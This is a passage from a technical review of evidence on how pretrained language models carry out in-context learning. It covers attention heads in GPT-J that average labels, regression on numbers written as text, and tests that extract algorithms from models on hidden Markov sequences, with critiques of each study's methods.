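| Random weights, but trained embeddings and normalization | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Random weights throughout | 0.09 | 0.15 |

A random network has not learned to do in-context learning, so the similarity in attention outputs cannot be evidence of in-context learning. The pretrained model does have an advantage in attention scores, but most of its lead over the fully random network comes from one dataset.

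Deutch and colleagues also point out that ordinary fine-tuning violates what they call layer causality. In a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, but in fine-tuning, the update to an early layer depends on gradients from later ones. They therefore tried a version in which each layer makes a prediction through the model's final readout and updates its weights from that prediction's error alone. Over six datasets, this raised the similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. These similarities are still low, and Deutch and colleagues caution that the larger updates in this version may account for some of the gain.

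Their criticism applies to the claim that prompting imitates fine-tuning of the transformer itself. The constructions of von Oswald and colleagues instead run gradient descent on a small regression function. Each layer needs only the remainders left by the previous layer, so these constructions satisfy layer causality. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) adds a construction in which attention can imitate a reinforcement learning update when the prompt lists earlier answers with scores, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves that the effect of context is equivalent to a change in MLP weights for blocks like those in Google's Gemma models. This result doesn't support the fine-tuning claim, because the change has to be recomputed for every token.

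### Label averaging in GPT-J

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* that language models predict by averaging the labels of the prompt's examples, with more weight on examples whose whole text is similar to the query. Two texts count as similar if they imply similar things about what comes next. The theory assumes that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate symbols from a hidden state that changes at random with fixed probabilities. Under this assumption, the Bayes-optimal prediction approaches such a weighted average as the prompt grows, up to an error that depends on how far the task departs from the pretraining text.

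Han and colleagues looked for this in GPT-J, which has 28 layers of 16 heads, using film-review sentiment as the main task. Just before the model predicted a label, most of its attention went to the end of the test input and the start of the prompt, but some was also clearly concentrated on the example labels. For each head, they took the largest attention weight within each example, averaged the labels with these weights, and compared the winning label with the model's prediction. The best head, in layer 17, matched the prediction 89.2% of the time. On five other datasets, the best head matched it between 63% and 84% of the time.

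These figures are less impressive than they look, because Han and colleagues picked the best of 448 heads and most of the tasks have only two classes. If the model tends to follow the most common label in the prompt, a vote with equal weights would also often agree with the model. Comparing each head with such a vote would show how much the similarity weights contribute.

The heads that best reproduced the model's predictions also tended to attend more to examples that resembled the test input. Two texts counted as similar here if the model, given each one alone, predicted similar next tokens. The correlations were not high. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, kernel regression with one head's features was right 97% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right 38% of the time. The regression and the model therefore disagreed on most inputs, although Han and colleagues count the result in favour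 of the kernel.

They acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain order sensitivity or why language models often cope well with random labels in the prompt, which would make a smoother's predictions random. Because they averaged the labels outside the model, the agreement is only a correlation. Disabling the head would test whether the prediction depends on it.

### Regression on numbers written as text

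Among tests of pretrained language models, those with numerical prompts are closest to the experiments with small transformers. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) gave 12 language models 50 examples as plain text and asked for the next output, with no further training and no written reasoning. In one task, the output depended linearly on one of three inputs, with a coefficient between 0 and 100.

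| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

The experiment rounded inputs to two decimals, which by itself would cause an average error of about 0.125 with such coefficients. Claude 3 Opus's error was therefore close to the lowest the rounded data allowed. A random forest, which predicts by averaging the labels of examples in the same region, had an error 38 times as large as Claude's. So Claude's predictions resembled a linear fit much more than a local average of labels. GPT-4's error isn't enough to tell which of the two its predictions resembled more.

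Vacareanu and colleagues designed new functions to reduce the risk that the models had seen the test problems before, though they could not rule it out. On one of these, shaped like a line with oscillations, eight of the ten best methods were language models. The language models did poorly on functions produced by random neural networks, which Garg's much smaller transformers learned well when trained on them.

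Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, ran a more controlled test on Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They drew functions of one to four inputs from Gaussian processes, some jagged and some smooth, and gave the models up to 49 noisy examples of each. With more examples, the models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian process regression and stayed well below the expected error of the nearest-neighbour rule.

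Beating the nearest-neighbour rule is a weak test of these models. The function values and the noise both have a variance of 0.001, so always predicting zero gives an average error of about 0.036, which is as low as the nearest-neighbour rule can get. Even a model that knew the function exactly would have an error of 0.025 because of the noise. Errors close to those of Gaussian process regression are better evidence that the models use the examples well, but many algorithms could produce errors in the narrow range between 0.025 and 0.036.

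Akata and colleagues also tried to infer the models' prior over functions, but their measure is biased towards jagged priors. For functions of one input, the models' predictions were most probable under a jagged prior, but so were predictions from a Gaussian process that assumed smooth functions.

Both studies compare predictions and do not examine the internal computation. The label-scaling test that Naim and colleagues ran on their networks would be easy to add.

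### A test of several algorithms at once

The most direct recent test uses hidden Markov sequences instead of pairs of inputs and labels. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters a stream of symbols and measured the probabilities they assigned to the next one. It compared these predictions with those of several algorithms across 75 settings and up to 4,096 symbols of context. The algorithms included linear predictors fitted to the last few symbols by online gradient descent or ridge regression; predictors that use products of those symbols, directly or through a kernel; and spectral methods, which use the frequencies of short symbol sequences.

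The language models usually approached the best possible predictions as the context grew, but no single algorithm matched them in every setting and at every context length. At long contexts, good algorithms all predict nearly optimally and are hard to tell apart, so a close match there would be weak evidence that the models use a particular one.

Dai and colleagues prove that transformers can express all of these candidates. Their construction for products of symbols resembles the MLP constructions for regression, with a ReLU layer computing the products and gradient descent fitting a linear map on top. To find out what the pretrained models use, they searched each layer for signals along the directions in which its vectors vary most, then altered those signals. The alterations changed the predictions, and the signals that mattered differed between kinds of sequence. Some early layers contained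 information about an algorithm that later layers bypassed. Later layers of GPT-J may likewise bypass the information that Han and colleagues found in its key vectors using only probes.

### The evidence for each component

There is more evidence about softmax attention than about MLP layers or normalization, and it suggests that some heads in a 6-billion-parameter model average labels. None of these studies looked for the pairs of opposite-sign heads that take gradient steps in small regression models. Such pairs are also less necessary for text classification, because a weighted vote can already select any class.

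The evidence for MLP layers is indirect. An MLP could compute the features in Dai's candidates that are products of symbols, but the analysis works with whole layers and does not separate MLPs from attention. To test whether MLPs play the role that small models suggest, one would have to disable MLP layers in a pretrained model and check whether it loses the nonlinear features but keeps the linear fit.

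None of these studies tested whether language models use normalization to divide. Final normalization bounds the outputs of a regression model, but in a language model it bounds the scores of the possible next tokens. A language model that writes a number digit by digit can still produce a number of any size.

The theorems showing that training converges to an in-context learning algorithm assume that the training prompts come from the task family itself, so they do not cover a model trained on ordinary text.
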